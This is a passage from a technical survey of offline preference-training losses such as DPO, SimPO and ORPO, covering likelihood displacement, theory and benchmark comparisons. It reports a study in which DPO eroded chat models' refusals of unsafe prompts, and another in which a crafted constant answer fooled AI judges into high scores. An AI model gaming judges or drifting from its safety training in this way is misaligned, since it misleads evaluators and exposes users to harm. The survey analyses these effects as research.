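| Unpaired data | KTO | Separate good and bad answers, scored against a reference point |
| | BCO | Classifier of good and bad answers, with a shifted reward |
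| | ULMA | Example answers and individually rated answers in one loss |

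## What theory shows about offline losses

The losses of DPO and IPO depend on a preference pair only through the margin $h$, which is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. Much of what researchers have proved about offline training follows from this. It explains how DPO can make good answers less likely and why new variants are easy to write down.

### Likelihood displacement

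As the worked pair showed, the DPO loss stays the same if both log-ratios fall by the same amount. That alone doesn't explain why they would fall, since every DPO step pushes the chosen answer up. The reason is that the two answers share the model's parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small DPO step on a single pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, and to first order

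$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta h \propto \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

The margin never shrinks. But if the answers are so similar that $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's probability, by more than the direct update raises it.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiment, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

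This happens because a model scores each token by taking the inner product of the model's internal state (the hidden embedding) and that token's vector, and DPO shifts the state along the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' vectors. To simplify, suppose the vectors lie on a single axis from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +0.5, which points toward "Yes". A unit step along that difference changes the scores by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions and change during training, but Razin and colleagues proved that the inner product of a token's vector with this difference still determines which other tokens gain most.

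For longer answers they derived a similarity score, CHES, which is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden embeddings minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. It has the same form as the condition on gradients above. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more the chosen answers' log-probability fell, and in low-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits separating the two answers, an explanation proposed earlier, did not predict the fall.

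Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They always labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Although no pair favored a harmful answer over a refusal, DPO on this data cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

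This is good evidence that displacement can be dangerous when the two answers hardly differ, at least in small models. It is less clear how often it does harm elsewhere. Razin and colleagues suggest that it is often benign in general chat training, since DPO has improved many chat models. Their theory treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, ignoring the network that produces them. For longer answers, they found it hard to characterize which alternatives gain probability.

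A fall in both probabilities may be desirable. If a dataset contains only mediocre answers, a policy that improves on them must take probability away from both answers in each pair. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated this with 100 answers described by 16 shared features, using preference pairs drawn from only 50 of the answers. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers and raised that of the best answer, which was not in the data. In a second simulation without shared features, probability still moved to unseen answers, but not to the good ones in particular.

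### Remedies for displacement

The obvious remedy is to make the loss depend on the chosen answer's own probability. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the extra term for the worked pair is 0.7. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −42 to −47 and the margin stayed at 5, the DPO loss would still be 0.474, but the extra term would rise to 0.783.

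Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. After one round of training on these pairs with DPO plus a log-likelihood term for the chosen solutions, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 61.8% for DPO alone. SFT on the chosen solutions reached 65.2%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 60.3%, so the two terms seem to work best together. The chosen solutions became more likely with the extra term and less likely without it. This fits the displacement explanation, but the extra term also trains the model more to imitate correct solutions, which could help for other reasons. Meta later used the term in training Llama 3.

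Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). It adds a penalty only when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model, and the penalty grows as the answer becomes less likely. The worked pair, with a log-ratio of +3, would incur no penalty.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, gave each answer a target of its own. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two log-ratios:

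$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \Big(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are +5 and −5. The worked pair's log-ratios of +3 and −2 give squared errors of 4 and 9, while log-ratios of −2 and −7 would give 49 and 4. The first term is 0.007 in both cases, so at this setting Cal-DPO is nearly pure regression onto the two targets. Xiao and colleagues prove that their method leads to an optimal policy, but they define calibration as matching the true rewards, which a preference dataset doesn't contain. In practice, they assign a reward of 1/2 to every chosen answer and −1/2 to every rejected answer, regardless of quality.

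Changing the data may help more than changing the loss in any of these ways. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but plain DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES similarity scores raised refusal rates by more.

### Coverage

Displaced probability can end up on answers that are absent from the data, as in the three-answer example from Zeng and colleagues, where the reference model gives the third answer no probability. The problem also occurs when preferences aren't unanimous. If people prefer the first answer to the second 75% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the RLHF optimum gives the three answers probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%.

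Policies of 60%, 20% and 20% and of 3%, 1% and 96% both have the same 3-to-1 ratio between the first two answers, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss. More comparisons of the first two answers would not distinguish these policies, and neither would replacing DPO's loss with another function of $h$.

RLHF does distinguish between these policies, because it samples answers from the policy and applies a KL penalty to them. A policy that gives the third answer a 20% probability will soon generate it, and the penalty is then infinite because the reference model gives that answer zero probability. If the reference probability were one in a million, the policy's KL divergence would be about 2.4, compared with 0.13 for the optimal policy.

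Song and colleagues proved this formally. Their condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that no policy can give any answer more than $C$ times its probability under the reference model. They assume the reference model also generated the data. If the condition holds, DPO falls short of the optimal policy by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the data. If it fails, some policy can have a tiny error on the data and still score minus infinity on the RLHF objective. They proved this failure for DPO and IPO and conjectured it for other offline contrastive losses. Online RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty keeps the policy in that region.

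These are worst-case results. Llama 3 has about $10^{255}$ possible 50-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-255}$, and $C$ must be at least about $10^{255}$. The guarantee for DPO is therefore useless for any language model, yet DPO often works. A bad policy with a low loss exists, but gradient descent from a sensible starting point won't necessarily reach it. The online guarantee also has a weakness, because it assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. If a reward model gave the third answer an enormous score, RLHF would favor that answer too.

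Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding only the missing KL penalty to DPO. Their hybrid, HyPO, estimates the KL divergence from fresh samples of the policy and needs no new labels. In a Reddit summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO still trailed PPO, so coverage probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of online training. Experiments that vary the sampling directly are better evidence on that point.

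### Families of losses

Six of IPO's seven authors also worked on *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which treats the choice of loss as an old problem. Predicting which of two answers a person prefers is binary classification, and statisticians have long had a catalogue of losses for that. Put $z = \beta h$ into any of them, and the result is a preference-training algorithm:

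| Classification loss | $f(z)$ | Preference method | Effect at large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | DPO | Push fades but never stops |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | SLiC | Push stops at $z = 1$ |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | IPO | Push reverses past $z = 1$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | None in early 2024 | Push fades but never stops |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0, 1-z)^2$ | None in early 2024 | Push stops at $z = 1$ |
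| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | None in early 2024 | Push fades but never stops |

The last three rows were ready-made variants, and all of them are covered by a general theorem. Tang and colleagues proved that, for any loss in the family, the policy that minimizes it is also the optimal RLHF policy for the reward function that minimizes the same loss. Proving this equivalence for a new loss in the family is therefore not evidence that it improves on the existing ones.

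The members are also hard to tell apart early in training. When the margin is small,

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2$$

This is a quadratic in $h$, like IPO's loss, so at the start of training every smooth loss in the family resembles IPO at some value of $\beta$. For example, DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ initially resembles the squared loss in the table with $\beta = 0.1$. The approximation can remain accurate well into training. For the worked pair, it gives a DPO loss of 0.4744, and the exact value is 0.4741.

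A second family comes from changing the penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) replaces the KL divergence with other f-divergences, which measure drift from the reference model using a convex function $\varphi$ of the ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The implicit reward becomes $\beta \varphi'(u)$ plus a constant that cancels. This works if the reference model gives every answer some probability and $\varphi'$ is invertible and undefined at zero, which rules out total variation and chi-squared. The usual KL divergence gives $\beta \log u$ and hence DPO. The forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models, gives $-\beta/u$ and a loss of 0.392 for the worked pair. This loss depends on more than $h$, but it still doesn't prevent displacement, because once the chosen answer has the higher $u$, shrinking both probabilities by the same factor widens the reward gap and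 lowers the loss.

These choices can be combined, so six classification losses and three divergences (the usual KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon) already give 18 variants, before adding length normalization, a constant margin or an SFT term. *TGDPO* (2025) introduces a variant with token-level rewards and recovers DPO, SimPO and R-DPO from it through different choices of a single function. *DPO Unchained* (2025) builds a broader framework from two component losses, in which IPO and ORPO each keep one of DPO's components and change the other.

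ORPO looks like an outsider because of its odds ratio, but it too has a simpler relative. Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the per-token average probabilities of the two answers. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, showed that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \underbrace{-(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda \log(1-P_l)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}} + \lambda \log\big(P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big)$$

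The existing method ASFT raises the chosen answer's probability and separately lowers the rejected one's. ORPO's loss is ASFT's plus the last term, which is never positive, so ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's. For the worked pair with $\lambda = 0.1$, ASFT's loss is 0.816 and the last term is −0.070, which gives ORPO's 0.746. Driving ASFT's loss to zero would also drive ORPO's to zero, but training on each loss can take a different path. Gorbatovski and colleagues class ORPO as a loss that compares two answers and ASFT as one that scores each answer alone, a distinction they consider the most important.

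*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) tests whether objectives are equivalent by using algebra to reduce each one to a standard form. Of 33 methods, nine share DPO's form, including several derived from game theory. KTO and GRPO don't reduce to it, because the weight they give a pair depends on more than the prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) conflicts with this result. It lists both as special cases of one general objective, but writes KTO's loss in a separate form. Gaikwad's test is coarse, though. It counts two methods as equivalent if they imply the same preference orderings and optimal decisions, and it groups SimPO with ORPO despite ORPO's SFT term.

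Many variants amount to a new choice of function in a known formula, which weakens the claim that each one is a separate discovery. Methods in the same family can still have very different optimal policies, as DPO and IPO do when preferences are unanimous.

### The ideal optimum and a single epoch

The equivalence theorems describe a policy that minimizes the loss exactly, but a few passes through the data end well before reaching that minimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's squared loss stops raising a margin at 10, whereas DPO's loss would keep raising it indefinitely. If training ends with margins around 5, it never reaches the point where IPO would stop and DPO would continue, even though this difference was the main argument for IPO.

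The KL penalty has a similar problem. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces it only at the optimal solution. Tang and colleagues showed that during training, offline losses penalize the squared margin on answers in the dataset, while the gradient of the true KL divergence depends on the policy's own answers. In their summarization runs, the squared margin and the KL divergence rose together near the reference model but not as the policy moved away. A correct theorem about the optimum can therefore be a poor guide to which variant drifts less after one epoch.

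Theories of a single training step, such as the gradient argument for displacement, have the opposite limitation. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured whether the push against rejected answers moved the model toward the answers it would eventually give. On prompts from a different dataset, the push moved the model away from those answers early in training and toward them later.

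## The benchmark results the variant papers reported

Theory does not settle which variant trains the best model, so the evidence for each one comes from experiments. Since 2024, many variant papers have reported nearly the same experiment. Researchers take an open model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, train a separate copy with each method on preference pairs built from the UltraFeedback dataset, and have a GPT-4-class model judge the copies' chat answers.

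### The standard experiment

The template comes largely from SimPO. Meng and colleagues released their data and trained models, and later papers reuse both. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B from two starting points each, for a total of four setups.

In the Base setups, the pretrained model was fine-tuned on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and then preference-trained on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts with answers from various models, and its preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, not from people. The Instruct setups started from the developer's released chat model and kept only UltraFeedback's prompts. The chat model wrote five answers to each prompt, a small reward model called PairRM scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. This data was on-policy at the start of training, though the training itself was still offline.

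### How the benchmarks score answers

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers score 50% by construction.

Long answers inflate raw win rates. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its concise answers won 22.9% of the time against its ordinary answers, and its detailed answers won 64.3% of the time.

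Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict $q$ on instruction $x$:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + \psi\, d_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the tested model's overall advantage over the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all 805 instructions with the length term removed.

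Suppose $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 0.6$, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the difficulty term, the model's win rate is 51% before the correction and 40% after it.

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. However, variant papers need to rank two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, which is harder than ranking 38 different models. The regression also corrects only for length, and Dubois and colleagues note that AI judges can favor other surface features, such as lists.

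Arena-Hard uses 500 harder, mostly technical prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, comparing each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the standard score has no length correction. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the judge grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

### SimPO's results

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2: before training | KTO | ORPO | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
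|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, in percent. SimPO's largest gains over DPO were 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, it never led by more than 0.3 points on the 10-point scale. Meng and colleagues concluded that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

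Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods. Six of the seven, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups. The exception was R-DPO, which beat DPO in three. Meng and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had tuned their baselines too little. If so, some of the earlier reported gains over DPO came mostly from comparing against a poorly tuned version of it.

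KTO and ORPO look much better on tasks with fixed answers. In the Mistral-Base setup, KTO had the highest average of any method on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, at 63.4 against 59.2 for DPO and 59.3 for SimPO. ORPO raised the GSM8K math score from 28.1% to 42.2%, while DPO and SimPO both lowered it to about 22%. The ranking of the methods therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Meng and colleagues ran KTO and ORPO themselves. They used a different optimizer from the KTO paper's and did not tune KTO's weights on good and bad answers, to which KTO is sensitive.

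Better preference data raised scores more than changing the loss did. When Meng and colleagues labeled the data with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, instead of PairRM, DPO's score in the Llama-3-Instruct setup rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. Switching from DPO to SimPO on the original data had raised the score by only 4.4 points.

The best model in the SimPO paper, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained with SimPO on ArmoRM's rankings, scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2. On the same leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version scored 55.0% and Claude 3 Opus 40.5%. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, SimPO training moved Gemma from 36th place to 25th. That was the best rank of any model under 10 billion parameters, but it did not show the lead over frontier models that the AlpacaEval score implies.

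### Tuning, baselines and chance

Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method. For DPO, they combined these with three values of $\beta$, giving 12 settings. They tried 48 settings for SimPO, which has two constants to tune besides the learning rate. The extra settings gave SimPO more chances of a lucky score. If all settings were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. This is too little to explain SimPO's gains of 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. A more serious risk is that DPO's best setting lay outside the small range they searched.

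The standard deviations in the SimPO paper, at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, are about what one would expect from the limited number of questions. They don't measure how much retraining with a different random seed would change the score, because each score comes from a single trained model. Some of the gaps between methods are small even without that uncertainty. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals for SimPO and DPO overlap in the Llama-3-Instruct setup, though not in Llama-3-Base.

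Reusing another team's models as baselines can make a comparison less fair. In *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) proposed showing the model the other answer in the pair while it learns from each one. They followed SimPO's data recipe and used the SimPO team's released models as baselines. With their change, DPO's Arena-Hard score in the Mistral-Instruct setup rose from 16.3% to 23.9%. But they trained their own models for three epochs, while the baselines had been trained for only one. Meng and colleagues had found that one epoch generally worked best, so the extra training may not have helped, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the new loss.

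These models also have at most 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the variants perform at larger scales. Meng and colleagues observed that the differences between algorithms shrink when the starting model is strong and the data is good, which would make the variants less useful to frontier labs. Their results only partly support this. With ArmoRM's rankings, SimPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate fell from 2.6 points to zero, but its length-controlled lead grew from 4.4 points to 5.5.

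### A constant answer that wins

High scores are also doubtful evidence of a model's quality. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the prompt. With a specially crafted text that answered none of the questions, a null model scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The best verified scores for real models at the time were 57.5%, 82.6% and 8.96. Length control made the problem worse on AlpacaEval 2, raising the null model's score from 76.9% to 86.5% because its answer was short.

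This attack was deliberate and does not suggest that any variant paper cheated. Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. But the attack shows that a judge can approve of a worthless answer, and preference training pushes a model toward text that a judge will approve of. In the Base setups, GPT-4 supplied the training labels and a newer GPT-4 model judged the answers. A loss that fits GPT-4's quirks more closely would score higher in those setups even if people saw no improvement.

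### What "alignment" meant

Variant papers mostly measured whether an AI judge preferred a model's chat answers, although they usually describe their subject as aligning models with human preferences or values. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench do not score harmlessness separately. Meng and colleagues say that UltraFeedback focuses mainly on helpfulness, and they acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty.

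The papers' closest measure of honesty was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the Llama-3-Instruct setup, the score rose from 51.7 to 59.0 with DPO and to 60.7 with SimPO. These gains are encouraging, but avoiding common misconceptions is only a small part of honesty. Li and colleagues' main results include no test of harmlessness or honesty.

The omission matters because preference training can make a model less safe without affecting its chat score. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO cut Llama 3's refusals of unsafe prompts by more than half. Someone who looked only at a win rate on ordinary instructions could easily miss that drop.

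### The same experiment in 2026

Papers on new variants still use much the same experimental setup. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced SimPO's two constants with a single target margin computable from the data before training. They used four of the SimPO team's datasets and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, again with GPT-4 models as judges. ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.

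Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, left about 50 of the most common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, out of DPO's sum. They followed SimPO's data recipe with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and gained about 3 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The gain depends on how many tokens are left out. With Llama 3, DPO scored 50.4%. Leaving out about 50 tokens raised the score to 53.1%, but leaving out about 25 lowered it to 48.2%, and leaving out about 100 lowered it to 42.7%.

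Lan's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, also reports improvements on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench after adding prior knowledge about rewards to DPO's loss.

With so many papers sharing a setup, one can compare their baselines. Three of them trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers, ranked by ArmoRM, and reported these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

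| Source | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 48.2 | 53.7 | +5.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | 51.9 | 55.6 | +3.7 |
| Saini and colleagues | 50.4 | 48.5 | −1.9 |

SimPO clearly outperforms DPO in its own paper but scores below it in a rival paper. Different tuning is the most likely reason. Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ and a margin of 3 on this kind of data, while Saini and colleagues settled on $\beta = 2.5$ and a margin of 1.375. DPO's score in the Mistral-Instruct setup also varies, from 26.8% in the SimPO paper to 20.3% in the ξ-DPO paper. This 6.5-point difference is slightly larger than the biggest gain over DPO that the SimPO paper reports on this benchmark. Scores from different papers are therefore nearly useless for ranking methods, which requires retesting them under equal conditions.

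Fan and colleagues also ran one test that needed no AI judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries, then ran each query to see whether it returned the right result. Preference training raised accuracy from 51.0% to 68.7% with SimPO and 69.0% with ξ-DPO, a difference of only 0.3 points between the two losses.

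## Controlled comparisons of the variants

When researchers retest the variants on the same model and data, most of the gaps reported in the variants' original papers shrink to a few points, and the ranking changes from one study to the next. The most consistent difference is that losses that compare the two answers in a preference pair tend to beat losses that score each answer separately. Even so, the choice between these two kinds of loss seems to matter less than picking a good learning rate and $\beta$.

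### Eight methods on shared grids

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons. They divided eight methods into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, which means that their preference terms depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Cal-DPO, ASFT, NCA and APO-Zero are pointwise. They push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, whatever the gap between them. (Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term, but its squared errors swamp it.)

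Every method started from the same SFT model. For most methods, the team searched three or four learning rates and at least six values of $\beta$. The whole project took about 650 GPU-days.

ORPO and ASFT didn't fit this scheme as published, because they combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate stage, dropped the SFT term from both losses, and added a $\beta$ that scales the log-odds. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the original one-stage ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The two-stage version reached 24.1% even before the team tuned $\beta$, compared with 23.4% for DPO. The study's strong results for ORPO therefore come from a modified version of the published algorithm.

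The table gives results from three of the tests. The first is how often GPT-4o preferred a 3-billion-parameter Llama's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries. The second is the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.1 8B after training on UltraFeedback. The third is the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on six math benchmarks, which are scored without an AI judge.

| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Math, 14B |
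|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (altered) | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (altered) | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

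On summarization, every method except ASFT won more than 90% of the time, and a pointwise method scored highest. On Arena-Hard with the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The same was true on AlpacaEval 2 and in repeat chat tests with Mistral 7B. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the pairwise-pointwise division gave the most extreme result on each of the 8B scores. This gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. In the 3B chat tests the two groups were hard to tell apart, and they overlapped on math with a 7B model.

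The pairwise methods do not rank in the same order on every test. SimPO leads on Arena-Hard, but its confidence interval overlaps DPO's, and it comes last of the four on math. In each of the table's three tests, the weakest method's gain over the SFT model is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also conclude that the choice of score, such as DPO's log-ratio or ORPO's log-odds, is secondary, but their own math results weaken this claim. They put two more scores, taken from other papers, into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. This is the cleanest test of the pairwise effect because nothing else changes. At 14B, the score from AlphaPO (a variant that reshapes SimPO's reward) gave 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss, while the forward-KL score gave 28.4% and 27.5%. Pairwise did better both times, but the pairwise forward-KL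 version trails DPO by 4.4 points even though both use the same logistic loss. Changing the score therefore lowered the result more here than switching from pairwise to pointwise did. The evidence supports treating log-ratios and log-odds as interchangeable, but not all scores.

The tuning wasn't perfectly even either. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO was run with only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of margin to $\beta$. KTO, which also scores answers one at a time, is missing.

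### Why comparing the answers might help

Suppose a policy gives both answers to some prompt a high log-ratio, +10 for the chosen one and +5 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 5 and the DPO loss is 0.474, the same as for the worked pair. Now take a pointwise loss in ASFT's form, with log-ratios as the scores:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta r_w) - \log \sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

The pointwise loss comes to 1.287. If the two log-ratios moved to +2.5 and −2.5, it would fall to 1.152, although the margin would be the same. The pointwise loss therefore falls when the model removes an offset that both answers share, while DPO's loss doesn't change.

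Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of a model's limited capacity to change in training on removing prompt-wide offsets, which leaves less for correcting pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The gap between the two kinds of loss should therefore appear on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has enough capacity to do both on an easy task, and neither loss achieves much on a very hard one.

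The hypothesis was tested on simulated preferences, using tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units and averaging results over 1,000 runs. When the data had no prompt-wide offsets, all the losses did equally well. When half of the prompts had a constant added to both answers' scores, pairwise losses did better in networks with about three hidden units, but this advantage disappeared in networks with more than four. In the 8B chat models, scores kept more of their prompt-wide offset after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the hypothesis predicts. The 3B results were mixed.

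The hypothesis is plausible, but "intermediate difficulty" is loosely defined. The same 3B model family counts as too strong for summarization and too weak for chat, and nobody measured difficulty independently of the results. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close again once a model is large enough for its task. If so, the one robust difference among these losses may not matter for frontier models, but the study tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

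Being unaffected by a shared offset also has a drawback, because it lets DPO lower the probability of both answers, as happens in likelihood displacement.

### Twenty variants at fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested more variants with less tuning. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the main test was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

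DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants did better and eight did worse. ORPO scored highest, 4.1 points above DPO, followed by DPOP at 3.9 points above. SimPO scored lowest, 11.5 points below DPO, which was the only statistically significant difference.

Li used a strict significance threshold to correct for multiple comparisons. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62% if the tests are independent, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to get 0.0026. ORPO's p-value was 0.013, so its result was not significant under the corrected threshold.

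ORPO may still produce a gain despite failing this test. Without the correction, a 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from about 1 to 7 points. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting effects of 1 point or more, but this looks far too optimistic. With five runs per method, a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs and a significance threshold of 0.0026, a variant would need a true gain of roughly 7 points to have an 80% chance of detection, and smaller gains would still be useful.

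Another problem is that many supposedly different runs were identical. Li discovered that a bug had kept the training seed from reaching the code that orders the data. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy reported for every variant, and it makes the p-values less reliable than five seeds would suggest.

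After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods three times each. SimPO was still far behind, at 38.7%. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. This is decent evidence that IPO has a modest advantage at these settings, which is in tension with the headline claim that no variant beats DPO.

### SimPO's fall and rise

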